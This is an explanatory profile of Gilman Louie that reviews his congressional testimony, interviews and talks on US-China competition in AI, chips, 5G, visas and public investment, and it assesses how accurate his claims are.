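# Gilman Louie's interviews, talks and congressional testimony on AI and technology competition

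## Who is Gilman Louie, and where has he spoken about AI?

Gilman Louie (born 1960) is an American venture capitalist who has spent much of his career connecting start-ups with US intelligence agencies. He was the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit founded in 1999 with CIA backing to fund start-ups whose technology those agencies can use. From 2018 to 2021 he served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created to advise it and the president. He also co-founded America's Frontier Fund, which invests in technologies it considers critical to US national security. In testimony, interviews and conference talks, he has argued that the United States is competing with China for leadership in AI and is moving too slowly.

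### Career

Louie began in video games and founded his first company in 1981, while in college. He designed the Falcon F-16 flight simulator and was the first to license Tetris from its Soviet developers, according to George Mason University's *Gilman Louie*, a short biography. Others later disputed the license. The toy company Hasbro bought his business, Spectrum HoloByte, in 1998, and he worked there until he took the In-Q-Tel job.

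Stanford University's *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley* summarizes a recorded session in which Louie told the history of In-Q-Tel. According to the summary, the firm's purpose was to get new technology from start-ups into government agencies without the delays of traditional defense contracting, and it judged an investment first by whether the agencies used the technology and only second by financial return. The summary also describes the firm as an experiment until the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the agencies urgently needed tools for counterterrorism and data analysis. Louie left in 2006.

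He then co-founded Alsop Louie Partners, an early-stage venture capital firm that invests in cybersecurity, entertainment and other fields. From 2016 to 2020 he was an expert adviser to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the Pentagon on technology. There he co-wrote reports on 5G mobile networks and on how the military buys and builds software. By the time Congress wanted people to study AI and national security, he had spent about two decades working between the technology industry and the intelligence agencies. He is not an AI researcher, and his authority on the subject comes from that experience.

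Two biographies disagree about which posts he holds now. Alsop Louie Partners' *Gilman Louie*, which is undated, lists him as a partner in the firm, chief executive of America's Frontier Fund, chairman of the National Intelligence University (a federal institution that educates intelligence staff) and chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. It describes his seats on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board as past positions. Milken Institute's *Gilman Louie*, a speaker page from an economic think tank, lists both seats as current, so the firm's page is probably more recent.

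Sources differ on his title at the fund. A 2025 version of America's Frontier Fund's *Team & Board of Directors* names him as chief executive, while The Cipher Brief (2024), a national security news outlet, introduced him as co-founder and managing partner. None of these biographies dates from 2026. Nothing suggests he has left the fund, but his title in 2026 and whether he still chairs the other two bodies are unconfirmed.

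### A former official who invests

Louie speaks as both a former official and an investor, and for part of his career he held the two roles at once. A George Mason University biography written while he sat on the NSCAI also lists him as chief executive and chairman of LookingGlass Cyber Solutions, which sold threat intelligence to customers including the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force and the National Security Agency. He was also a director of Maxar, a satellite imagery company with military and intelligence clients.

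So he helped recommend more federal spending on security technology while running one company that sold such technology to the federal government and helping to oversee another. He did not hide this, and he was not alone. The commission's chair was a former head of Google, and Louie has pointed out that the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon also took part. Anyone with direct knowledge of the industry was likely to have a stake in it. Still, he stands to gain if governments follow his calls for public investment, which is a reason to consider his arguments separately from his credentials.

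He sometimes moves between the two roles within one conversation. In a March 2023 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis (*moonshots ep54 gilman louie global ai conflict transcript*, 2023), Louie described himself and others as "trying to wear our government hats" when they urge AI companies to regulate themselves. Minutes later he explained how qualified investors could put money into his fund. Diamandis blurred the distinction further by calling the fund "effectively our Sovereign wealth fund", although sovereign wealth funds belong to states and America's Frontier Fund is a private non-profit.

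### The commission

Congress set up the NSCAI through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the annual laws that set US defense policy. It asked for advice on how to advance AI, machine learning and related technologies for national security. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

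The commissioners started work in March 2019 and had received more than 200 briefings, some of them classified, by that November. They sent Congress recommendations as they went, and lawmakers began turning these into law before the final report was finished. James Langevin, who chaired one of the two House subcommittees that later questioned the commissioners, said that one early package had led to 13 provisions in the defense act for fiscal year 2021. His remarks are in the printed record of that hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Senator Joni Ernst, who co-sponsored the legislation behind the commission, said the same act included 20 or more of the commission's recommendations.

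The commission split its work into what it called lines of effort. Langevin introduced Louie as the commissioner for three:

- protecting and building on US advantages in AI
- marshaling global cooperation
- analyzing threats and planning responses to them

In practice, this took him well beyond AI software. According to the older George Mason University biography, he led work on trusted semiconductors, 5G, quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and biology. Another commissioner, Mignon Clyburn, formerly of the Federal Communications Commission, handled ethics and the government workforce. This division of work helps explain why Louie's public remarks from these years focus so much on chips and networks.

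The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The 751-page report contained more than 100 recommendations, along with draft bills and executive orders that Congress and the president could adopt. The commission dissolved on October 1, 2021.

### What the final report concluded

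The report's main claim about China was that it "possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" in AI within a decade if current trends did not change, as Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told the House in *Joint Written Testimony*. They said the United States was still ahead in critical areas, but that its lead was shrinking.

The commissioners said the government was neither organizing nor investing to win the competition, and was not prepared to defend the country against AI-enabled threats such as disinformation, cyberattacks and drone swarms. They wanted the country to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Work explained at the hearing that for the military, this meant having the foundations in place by then to use AI widely. The commissioners warned that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within the decade if they did not adopt AI faster.

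The commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president, and a new academy to train digital experts for government service. They asked Congress to double non-defense funding for AI research every year, so that it reached $32 billion a year by 2026, and the Pentagon to raise its own AI research to $8 billion a year by 2025. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing.

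Commissioners did not always state the warning with the same care. At a webinar two months later, transcribed as Brookings Institution's *A National Strategy for AI Innovation* (2021), Schmidt said the commissioners agreed that without action soon "we will lose", and that the country would be unlikely to regain its lead for generations. That is much stronger than the written testimony, which said China had the means to overtake the United States and might do so. Outside readers also have to take some of the case about rival states on trust, because the intelligence on what competitors were doing with AI was summarized in a classified annex, as Work told the House.

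### Terms of the debate

The commission's language is a clear example of race framing, the view that AI is above all a contest between states and that the chief danger is a rival getting ahead. Safety-focused people worry first about harm from AI systems themselves, whoever builds them. Many of them most fear loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

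To address faulty AI, the commissioners called for better testing and for a public statement that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The main reason Schmidt and colleagues gave for making systems reliable was that leaders would not adopt unpredictable ones and Congress would not pay for them. Their testimony does not mention loss of control in the sense above.

Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods or technology, such as advanced chips, to named countries. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks. Louie worked on the commissioners' effort to protect US advantages, and they wanted to modernize both export controls and investment screening as part of it.

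Louie has rejected a moratorium, an agreed or legally required halt to building AI systems above some level of capability, partly because the code is already public. That argument applies most directly to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### Where he has spoken

Most of Louie's public record on AI is audio, and only two of his appearances have a professional transcript: the House hearing of March 2021 and the Brookings webinar, where he answered questions on intelligence work and chips. The written statement for the hearing was a joint one from four people, so only his spoken testimony and answers there are certain to be his own words.

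The Moonshots transcript is a weaker source because it is machine-generated, does not identify speakers, and contains errors such as "spun Nick" for "Sputnik" and "inel" for "In-Q-Tel". The meaning is usually clear, but quotes from it may not be exact.

Other appearances have a recording but no transcript. The Boston radio station WBUR broadcast part of its conversation with Louie on *On Point*, then posted all 43 minutes as *Gilman Louie On The Global AI Warfare And Its Ethical Challenges*. While Louie was a commissioner, former New York Times correspondent Craig S. Smith interviewed him twice for the podcast Eye on AI, first in *Episode 41* (2020) and then in *Great Power Competition in the Digital Age with Gilman Louie*. Louie also discussed the final report in AI Today Podcast's *Interview with Gilman Louie* (2021) and his fund's work in The Realignment's *How America Can Win the Frontier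 Technology Renaissance*. In August 2024, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, released an interview with him on its podcast Stop the World. He also appeared on Vikram Mansharamani's podcast, though the episode's date and subject are unconfirmed.

The hosts' published descriptions of these episodes can mislead. The blurb for In AI We Trust?'s *How will we respond to this 'Sputnik' moment?* describes Louie as the chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a post he had left in 2006. The episode's title suggests that the United States is having a Sputnik moment, a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. In the Diamandis interview, Louie seems to say that China had the Sputnik moment, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion of the board game Go. He may have put it differently on In AI We Trust?, but the title isn't enough to show what he said there.

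| Date | Venue and host or committee | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 2020 | Eye on AI, *Episode 41*; Craig S. Smith | AI hardware, 5G and Huawei | 43-minute recording; no transcript found |
| Undated, while a commissioner | Eye on A.I., second interview; Craig S. Smith | Great power competition and technology diplomacy | Description; no transcript found |
| March 12, 2021 | U.S. House of Representatives; subcommittees of the Armed Services and the Oversight and Reform committees | The NSCAI's final recommendations | Full printed record |
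| May 17, 2021 | Brookings Institution webinar; John R. Allen | AI in intelligence work; chips | Full transcript |
| July 29, 2021 | WBUR, *On Point*; Meghna Chakrabarti | Global AI competition and its ethics | 43-minute recording; no transcript found |
| 2021 | AI Today Podcast; Kathleen Walch and Ron Schmelzer | The NSCAI's final report | Description only |
| Undated | In AI We Trust?; Miriam Vogel and Kay Firth-Butterfield | Government's role in responsible AI | Description only |
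| Recorded March 2023, released July 2023 | Moonshots; Diamandis | The US, China and AI regulation | Machine transcript |
| Undated | The Realignment, episode 423 | Investing in frontier technology; competition with China | Description only |
| Undated | Milken Institute panel | US economic growth | Video link; no transcript found |
| August 9, 2024 | Stop the World; Australian Strategic Policy Institute | Technology innovation and investment | No transcript found |
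| December 5, 2024 | The Cipher Brief podcast | His career; the technology race with China | Description; no transcript found |
| Undated | Stanford University session; Ernestine Fu Mak | The history of In-Q-Tel | 76-minute recording and summary |
| Unconfirmed | Vikram Mansharamani's podcast | Unconfirmed | No transcript found |

No talk by Louie from 2025 or 2026 could be confirmed, at the RSA Conference (a large annual cybersecurity meeting) or elsewhere. The Stanford session may be that recent, since its page has no date. Otherwise, his latest known remarks on AI are from December 2024, and the only ones with transcripts are from 2021 and early 2023.

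## What did Louie tell Congress in 2021?

On March 12, 2021, less than two weeks after the commissioners submitted their final report, Louie testified to two House subcommittees alongside Schmidt, Work and Clyburn. He mainly argued that rival states were exploiting the openness of American society. He wanted the government to protect data, research and young companies from those states, and to make it easier for foreign scientists to stay.

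Much of his opening statement repeats the joint written testimony. Both warn that adversaries are collecting data on Americans' "beliefs, behavior, and biological makeup" and call the danger a "gathering storm". His answers to members, in the U.S. House of Representatives record of the hearing, show more of his own views.

### His opening statement

Louie began with the country's dependence on digital systems, which gives adversaries new ways to attack. He said they were using AI to improve disinformation and cyberattacks, and were building profiles of individual Americans in order to manipulate or coerce them. He proposed a response to each threat:

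- **Disinformation:** a government task force and an operations center that runs around the clock.
- **Data harvesting:** better security for government databases, a national data protection law, and more attention to data when officials review foreign investments and supply chains.
- **Cyberattacks:** defenses that use AI themselves.
- **Biological threats:** a place for biosecurity among the top priorities of national security policy.

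The last of these is a goal with no program for reaching it. Louie justified it by pointing to the pandemic, while Schmidt and colleagues argued that AI will speed up biotechnology and that some of the results may threaten US security.

He then turned to the theft of research and technology. He asked Congress to modernize export controls and investment screening, treat intellectual property policy as a security matter, and help universities and laboratories assess risks and defend their networks. Later he told Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, that universities and companies find it very hard to protect themselves against a state, and that the country should concentrate on what is "most vital". He did not say who would decide what is vital. He also told the subcommittees that open science is one of America's advantages over China. Open science means publishing results that rivals can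 read, which makes it difficult to choose what to protect.

In the last part of the statement, Louie urged the intelligence agencies to use AI at every stage, from collecting information to analyzing it. He also urged them to give their science and technology leaders more power, use more public information, and pair analysts with machines in ways that support human judgment. He repeated the commission's view that intelligence will benefit from AI more than any other national security mission, but gave no example.

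### Military software and private companies

James Langevin, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the Pentagon could field AI faster by avoiding its normal buying process. Louie replied that the process suits hardware, because the military buys a large system and improves it through big, infrequent upgrades, but software needs constant changes and in that sense "never ends". He described software and AI as "joined at the hip", so a department that buys software badly will also struggle to get good AI.

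The Pentagon normally pays for research, purchases and maintenance from separate accounts, which suits software poorly because the same team often does all three at once. Congress had already created a faster way to buy software and a pilot that let some programs pay for it from a single budget category, or "color of money". Louie called the single category "only a start" and said the Pentagon also needed buyers who understood software and the basics of AI.

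After the hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Louie in writing which parts of AI the Pentagon should master itself and which it should leave to private firms. Louie replied that the Pentagon should think of partnership rather than "reliance", and should not duplicate what industry already does. He said it should buy commercial products whenever possible and pay for government-only systems where the market has nothing suitable. He thought commercial products would be especially useful for administration and logistics, but accepted that some systems used in military operations would have to meet unique needs.

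He still wanted the Pentagon to have a core of deep experts, and enough skill across the ranks for troops to update applications close to the fighting. He also suggested it publish an unclassified list of military problems that companies could help solve. But he did not name a type of AI the government must be able to build itself, or separate the near term from the long term, as Moulton had asked. In-Q-Tel is based on the same principle as his preference for commercial technology.

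### Visas for foreign scientists

Louie told Langevin that talented people go to democracies because they can pursue their own ideas there. He said China knew it could not compete with the top 1 percent of AI talent in the United States, and so planned to apply what Americans discovered. He gave no evidence for this account of Chinese strategy.

Louie recommended three changes to immigration policy. He wanted to expand the O, M and J visa programs, which cover people of extraordinary ability, vocational students and exchange visitors. He argued that AI moves too fast for officials to rely on traditional evidence of talent, such as published work. He also wanted a wider route for entrepreneurs, and a visa for anyone who earns a doctorate in science, technology or another critical field, subject to "appropriate screening". He did not describe the screening. His plan depends on it because he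 wanted to open laboratories to foreign researchers while protecting those same laboratories from theft.

Immigration caused the sharpest exchange of the hearing. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether immigrants should take a math and science test. Louie said that science and technology should be "one of the testing variables" for the doctoral route. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objected to a test, Louie said that no commissioner was advocating a general test.

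### Sharing spectrum for 5G

Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican, asked why one company should have a monopoly on 5G spectrum in partnership with the Defense Department. Louie, who had co-written the Defense Innovation Board's 5G report, said he opposed a monopoly. He was concerned that fast 5G networks need large, unbroken blocks of radio spectrum, and that the military uses some of those frequencies for radar, air defense and satellite communications.

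Louie proposed letting commercial networks share military frequencies at places or times where they would not interfere with military systems. He compared the alternative to selling each lane of a freeway to a different company and forbidding anyone to change lanes. Schmidt said an existing sharing scheme in the 3.5 gigahertz band had proved that the idea works.

Louie said average US 5G speeds were below 50 megabits per second, while China's were 300 and heading for 1 gigabit (1,000 megabits). By those figures, China's 5G was at least six times as fast. Schmidt had just told Foxx that China was perhaps ten times ahead in both speed and number of towers, but neither man named a source.

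Louie also described 5G as the highway on which AI would drive. This makes sense for vehicles and other machines that need a fast mobile connection. But phone network speeds are a poor guide to who leads in AI more broadly, because developers train large models in data centers, which do not depend on 5G.

### China's timetable

Louie told Grothman that China had publicly set three goals: to compete with the United States in AI by 2025 under its Made in China 2025 plan, to surpass US capabilities by 2030, and to be able to win "in any domain anywhere in the world" by 2049. These dates appear in Chinese policy, but Louie merged several documents and made the last goal more aggressive than the original.

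Louie gave the right date for China's AI goal, 2025, but named the wrong plan. Made in China 2025, issued in 2015, is a manufacturing plan that aimed to upgrade ten sectors and reduce their dependence on foreign parts. The AI goal comes from a separate plan that China's State Council issued in 2017, which called for major breakthroughs and a world-leading position in some AI technologies by 2025.

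His 2030 claim is better supported. The 2017 plan called for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation by then, which would mean overtaking the United States. Stephen Lynch, who chaired the other subcommittee, had cited the same plan at the start of the hearing.

The People's Republic will turn 100 in 2049. In 2017 Xi Jinping said that China should have "world-class" armed forces by the middle of the century, but he did not set a goal of winning any conflict anywhere in the world. That was Louie's interpretation, though he presented it to Congress as China's stated aim.

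Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, raised a different problem with such dates, saying that China would probably claim to lead in AI by 2030 whether or not it succeeded. The plans are good evidence of what Chinese leaders want, but they cannot show whether China will achieve it.

### Chinese investment in start-ups

Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked how widely Chinese investors were buying into American AI start-ups. Louie gave no figure but said they were active throughout the country. He said some only wanted to make money, while others were "suspect". He complained that CFIUS was still "fundamentally a voluntary series of regulations". He wanted companies working on AI, microelectronics, quantum computing, biotechnology or other critical technologies to disclose any direct or indirect investment from countries such as China and Russia.

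Calling CFIUS voluntary was an overstatement. Congress had made some filings compulsory in a 2018 law, and Treasury rules had been in force since February 2020. Investors had to file before some deals that gave a foreign government a substantial interest in a sensitive US business, and before certain investments in companies with critical technologies. From October 2020, the second requirement generally depended on whether the company would need a US export license to send its technology to the investor's country.

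Louie was right that most filings remained voluntary. The export license test left a gap for AI in particular because much AI software needed no license, so a Chinese investor could often buy a stake in an AI start-up without having to notify CFIUS. That gap makes another of his complaints more important, that technology companies had waited years for the government to list the technologies it considered critical. The Commerce Department had controlled a few narrow items by then, but a broader list would have required filings for more investments.

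The commission asked for wider disclosure requirements for investors from competitor nations, while Louie said that companies had a responsibility to disclose. Disclosure could be hard for a start-up financed by a venture fund, because it may not know who the fund's investors are. Louie accepted that most investments would be harmless. He suggested reviewing the filing requirements for venture capital and having start-ups' law firms help them comply.

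### Cyber defense and autonomous weapons

Louie made two statements about human control that seem to conflict. Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, asked him about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that attackers control remotely. Louie said it was "a losing strategy" for American defenses to still have people "in the loop rather than on the loop" when AI-driven botnets work at machine speed.

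Louie argued that a cyberattack can spread faster than an analyst can approve each response. With a person in the loop, the machine must wait for approval before it acts, while with a person on the loop, it acts by itself and the person supervises and can intervene. An automated defense with a person on the loop might disconnect an infected computer at once and alert an analyst afterward.

Earlier in the hearing, Khanna asked how people would keep control of military decisions. Work cited Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and said a human would always make decisions about human life. Louie added that the United States must follow international humanitarian law and hold commanders accountable for deploying autonomous weapons.

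The two positions are compatible as Louie stated them, because a commander can be responsible for a system that acts without human approval. He said that commanders must answer for deploying a weapon, which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. The directive does not require such approval either. The version in force in 2021 allowed some supervised weapons to act on their own against incoming attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and it exempted cyber systems.

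A supervisor still has little real control over a system that acts too quickly to be stopped, and accountability comes only after the damage. Schmidt and colleagues applied the argument about speed to drone swarms and missile raids as well as cyberattacks, so it covers more than software that protects networks. Louie also told DeSaulnier that the United States should "defend forward" instead of waiting behind stronger defenses. In cyber operations this usually means disrupting attackers on networks outside one's own. A mistake by an automated system there could damage someone else's hospital or power supply, and Louie did not say whether he would want a person to approve such actions first.

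### His other appearances before Congress

Louie had testified at least once before, at a House hearing on May 10, 2002, when he was president and chief executive of In-Q-Tel. The other witnesses included the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. No other congressional testimony from his In-Q-Tel years has been found.

Louie returned to Congress on June 15, 2022, to testify about supply chains. He was by then chief executive of America's Frontier Fund, but said he was speaking in a personal capacity. The Senate Finance Committee's *Supply Chain Resiliency* (2024) is a full printed record of the hearing, including his remarks on technology and China.

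In *Prepared Statement*, Louie (2022) blamed three market failures for American dependence on foreign chips. Investors had put too little money into basic technologies, Asian governments had made it artificially attractive to build abroad, and advanced factories were too expensive and difficult to build at home. US venture capitalists had invested $9 billion in hardware start-ups in 2021, compared with $124 billion in software. Without new federal funding, a chip factory would cost 30 to 50 percent more to build and run over ten years in the United States than in East Asia.

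Louie wanted the government to use public money and tax credits to attract private investors, and he wanted more technology centers away from the coasts. He also proposed adding democracy to the environmental, social and governance standards that many investors use, so that companies would disclose the risks of operating in authoritarian countries. For investors from allied countries, he suggested a fast track modeled on the TSA PreCheck program for airline passengers. He did not think the United States could produce everything itself, and estimated that bringing home the whole microelectronics supply chain would cost $1 trillion.

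Some of Louie's spoken claims were less precise than his written ones. He told Senator John Cornyn that US companies invest 100 times more in Chinese companies than China invests in American ones. His written statement gives a similar ratio, $14 billion to $141 million, but only for electronics manufacturing projects. He also told Cornyn that Made in China 2025 set a date for China to decouple from the United States. A year earlier, he had cited the same plan as a deadline for competing in AI. Decoupling is closer to the plan's purpose, since it aimed to replace many foreign components, but China was not planning to cut all economic ties.

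### What happened to his proposals

Louie had the most success on chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion, mostly for semiconductor factories and research. In a written answer to the Senate Finance Committee, Louie welcomed the funding but called it "just the beginning" and urged the government to spend it quickly and carefully. The Pentagon also moved toward his view of software in March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the faster buying route the preferred one for software development and told officials to look to commercial products.

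His proposal for doctoral graduates came close to becoming law. In February 2022 the House passed a bill that would have exempted many people with science and engineering doctorates from the annual limits on green cards, but Congress left the exemption out of the final CHIPS law. The Biden administration made it easier for some scientists to qualify under existing rules, including those for O visas. But in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, another visa that technology companies use.

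The government made partial progress on spectrum. An auction that began in October 2021 opened another 100 megahertz to 5G companies, with protections for military systems in some areas. A 2025 law called for more auctions but excluded a neighboring band that the military uses heavily for radar.

Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 require US investors to report some Chinese deals in chips, quantum computing and AI, and ban others. These rules cover American money going to China, whereas Louie had asked in 2021 for compulsory disclosure of Chinese and Russian money. In May 2025, the Treasury announced plans for a program similar to his proposed fast track for allies.

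The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which opened in 2022 under the director of national intelligence, was close to the disinformation center Louie proposed. In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to dismantle it and move its core functions elsewhere. Whether Congress or the administration changed course on any of these measures in 2026 is unconfirmed.

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Louie had made much the same complaint five years earlier, though he was mainly concerned about universities and start-ups, while the main concern in 2026 was AI labs.

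## What has Louie said in interviews about China and public investment?

In interviews, Louie has argued that leadership in AI matters because countries spread their values through the AI systems they build, and that private investors will not fund the necessary hardware without public help. His testimony to Congress was mostly about how to protect American technology.

Most of this section draws on three conversations. The March 2023 Moonshots interview covers AI in the most detail. The Record's *Gilman Louie and the dance with Wolf Warriors* is an interview from the June 2022 RSA Conference, which the outlet edited for clarity. SNS's *Cyber-Attacks* (2024) is a transcript of a November 2023 conference talk, his most recent appearance with a full transcript.

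### Whose values AI systems carry

Louie told Diamandis that the contest with China extends beyond missiles to which "cultural biases" go into the information systems people rely on. He thinks an unbiased system is impossible, because people and machines use bias as a shortcut to make judgments, so he wants models "biased the way we want them biased".

Louie warned that if Western countries moved too slowly, everyone's products could be built on Chinese AI. He cares so much about whose platforms the world adopts because developers shape a model's judgments when they choose the text it learns from and train it to prefer some answers to others. Those leanings can then spread to the products other companies build on the model.

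Louie said Chinese officials use AI to improve public services, such as garbage collection, because they fear that an unhappy population will revolt. They also use it for monitoring and social scoring, which he disliked. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, told the Carnegie Endowment that a major concern is China dominating the "global AI stack", meaning the layers of technology from chips to applications.

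There is good evidence that governments can influence what models say. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek has refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. It is less clear that this political bias must spread to countries that build on Chinese models. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions on such topics. Retraining may miss subtler biases, but a country that builds on a Chinese model does not have to accept all of its political bias.

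Louie also told American companies not to apply their own ethics "blindly" in Europe. He did not explain how they could export American values through their models while also respecting European ones.

### Leading instead of winning

Diamandis asked how important it was for the United States to win. Louie answered that winning was the wrong idea and later said "the goal is to lead not to win", because winning implies a game that ends. In the 1980s, the religious scholar James Carse popularized the distinction between finite games, which people play to win, and infinite games, which they play to keep the game going. Louie considered AI an infinite game. In his view, a country leads when others choose to build on its technology and follow its example.

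This view is milder than Schmidt's warning that a country that loses its lead might not regain it for generations. If the game never ends, a country that falls behind can catch up. It also has a reason to be a good partner, because it needs other countries to want its technology.

Louie does not always keep to the distinction. Later in the same interview he said "we want to win this leadership competition". At the launch of his fund he said the country must do more to win the "great nation competition", according to CyberScoop's *White House backed fund promises to accelerate ‘deep tech’ advancements in cybersecurity*. His advice to move faster is also much the same under either idea.

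The idea holds only if no country gets a lasting lead. Diamandis had opened by repeating another speaker's prediction that whoever dominates AI in the next five years will stay dominant. That could be true if an early lead makes each further advance easier, and the game would then have a winner. Louie did not say why he thought otherwise.

### A weak China and a weak United States

In June 2022 Louie told The Record that Chinese leaders see their country as a power returning to the top, not an emerging one. He said they remember that it had the world's largest economy in 1820, before what they call a century of humiliation, and believe they must get past the United States to regain that position.

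Louie worried most about the years from 2027 to 2035. He said China would finish modernizing its military in 2027, but the next generation of American ships and aircraft would not arrive until 2035. He thought this gap might tempt China to invade Taiwan, where he said one company, TSMC, made 90 percent of America's advanced chips. But he thought Russia's failures in Ukraine had made Chinese commanders more cautious. They would have to supply an army across open water, and they had few good non-commissioned officers.

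Louie's dates overstate the gap. He said China had moved its modernization deadline from 2035 to 2027, but Chinese leaders had added 2027 as a milestone and kept 2035 as the date for basically completing modernization. He also said China was on schedule to overtake the US economy by 2030. Many forecasters then expected something similar, but the US lead, measured in dollars, grew over the next few years.

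Louie said his biggest fear was "a weak China and a weak United States". Leaders with trouble at home may look for an enemy abroad, and they are more likely to risk a war if the enemy looks weak. He repeated part of this in November 2023, saying, "We want China's economy to be strong."

Louie wants other countries to depend less on China. At the time, he was leading a network of investors from the Quad countries (the United States, Japan, Australia and India). He said the four countries produce about 37 percent of the world's output and China 17 to 18 percent, and that buying nearly all batteries or drug ingredients from China is therefore a choice. He also said the Quad's economy was more than two and a half times the size of China's, but by his percentages it is just over twice as large.

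### Sputnik and AlphaGo

Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States created NASA and the agency that became DARPA, and passed a law to fund science education. People who call something a Sputnik moment usually want a similar burst of public spending.

According to the hosts' description of his *In AI We Trust?* episode, Louie used earlier periods of technological change to argue that the United States had a chance to set the standards for AI. The phrase "Sputnik moment" in the episode's title may be the hosts' own.

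In the Moonshots interview, Louie agreed that the AI race was like the space race. He said China's Sputnik moment was AlphaGo's victory at Go, and called ChatGPT "our AI moment". AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked Chinese player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. China published its national AI plan that July. Louie argued from this that China was the first to commit to AI as a nation, and that Washington was only now taking it seriously.

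The match probably got Chinese officials' attention, but their policy began earlier. The State Council had included AI in its Internet Plus plan in July 2015. The comparison between Sputnik and ChatGPT is weaker, because Sputnik frightened Americans as the work of a rival government, whereas an American company built ChatGPT. Louie said that most AI innovation happens in universities and companies, so a government program like Apollo would not have the same role. The space race also had a finish line, the Moon, which does not fit his idea of an endless game.

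The first Sputnik moment also led many American politicians to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

An audience member asked whether the public would support AI as it had supported the Moon program. Louie said this had already happened, but he cited Congress's response to the commission's report rather than public opinion. He said the country would spend $1.6 trillion on technology, the most since Apollo, without naming the programs or the years. Federal research spending was close to 2 percent of the economy in the mid-1960s and below 1 percent when he spoke.

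### How In-Q-Tel works

Louie begins his case for public money with history. In the 2023 talk he said people in Silicon Valley "tend to rewrite history" by starting it with Intel and Apple, when the region's technology industry grew from military spending on radar and electronic warfare in the 1940s. He also said Tesla, Google and Oracle could all trace their beginnings to a close relationship with the government. This claim is fair for Oracle, which had the CIA as an early customer, and for Google, whose founders worked on a federally funded research project. It is less true of Tesla, which received a large federal loan in 2010, about seven years after it was founded.

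In-Q-Tel was his own attempt to renew that relationship. Its method has five main steps:

1. Intelligence agencies describe a problem, and cleared staff rewrite it so that it gives away no secrets.
2. In-Q-Tel looks for a start-up whose product could help.
3. It buys a small stake and usually pays the company to adapt the product.
4. Agency staff test the product, and the agency buys it if it is useful.
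5. In-Q-Tel puts any profit into further work, since as a non-profit it has no shareholders.

Palantir, a data analysis company, is the best-known example. In-Q-Tel invested $1.25 million in Palantir when other venture firms would not meet its founders, according to *The Man Who Taught the CIA to Invest*, an unsigned YesPress profile. Palantir's chief executive later said that access to CIA analysts was worth more than the money.

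According to Stanford University's summary of his session there, Louie said that intelligence officers were as hard to win over as founders, and that he constantly had to structure investments to avoid causing political trouble.

In-Q-Tel shows that a government can get useful technology by being a small investor and an early customer, but not that public money can rebuild an industry. The firm had about $1 billion in assets by January 2025, according to New America's *How the CIA Got into the Venture Capital Game* (2025). When The Record asked Louie to imagine having $1 billion to invest, he said it was not enough and asked for $25 billion to build one advanced chip factory in the United States.

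### Why investors avoid hardware

Louie told The Record that investing in chips, robotics and advanced manufacturing looked "foolish" to venture capitalists. For 20 years software had been "like printing money", and investors could sell companies for 40 times their annual revenue. A hardware company needs much more capital and, he said, about ten years to develop, which is roughly how long a typical venture fund has to return its investors' money.

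Louie thought the software boom had relied on older and harder investments in companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, and that American technology would "run out of gas" without new ones. He admired China's list of priorities, which included microelectronics, quantum science and synthetic biology, and said America's list was social networks. He wanted a "grand bargain" between technology companies, Wall Street and industry that would also create work outside a few rich cities.

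Louie overstated a real problem when he claimed that 90 percent of innovation jobs were in five coastal cities. Researchers at Brookings and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calculated in 2019 that five metropolitan areas had produced about 90 percent of the recent growth in such jobs. Those areas held less than a quarter of all such jobs.

His description of investors is also out of date. By 2025 private investors were putting billions of dollars into AI chips, humanoid robots and military drones. His argument still holds for products that don't benefit from the excitement about AI, such as the older types of chip used in cars.

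### America's Frontier Fund

Louie's fund is meant to pay for technologies that other investors avoid. He told Diamandis that it would start companies by matching scientists with people who know how to run a business. It would invest beyond the coasts, in places such as Purdue University, New Mexico and Ohio, and raise much of its money from states and pension funds. He also thought AI simulations would bring fusion and quantum computing within 5 to 10 years, soon enough for investors to earn a return.

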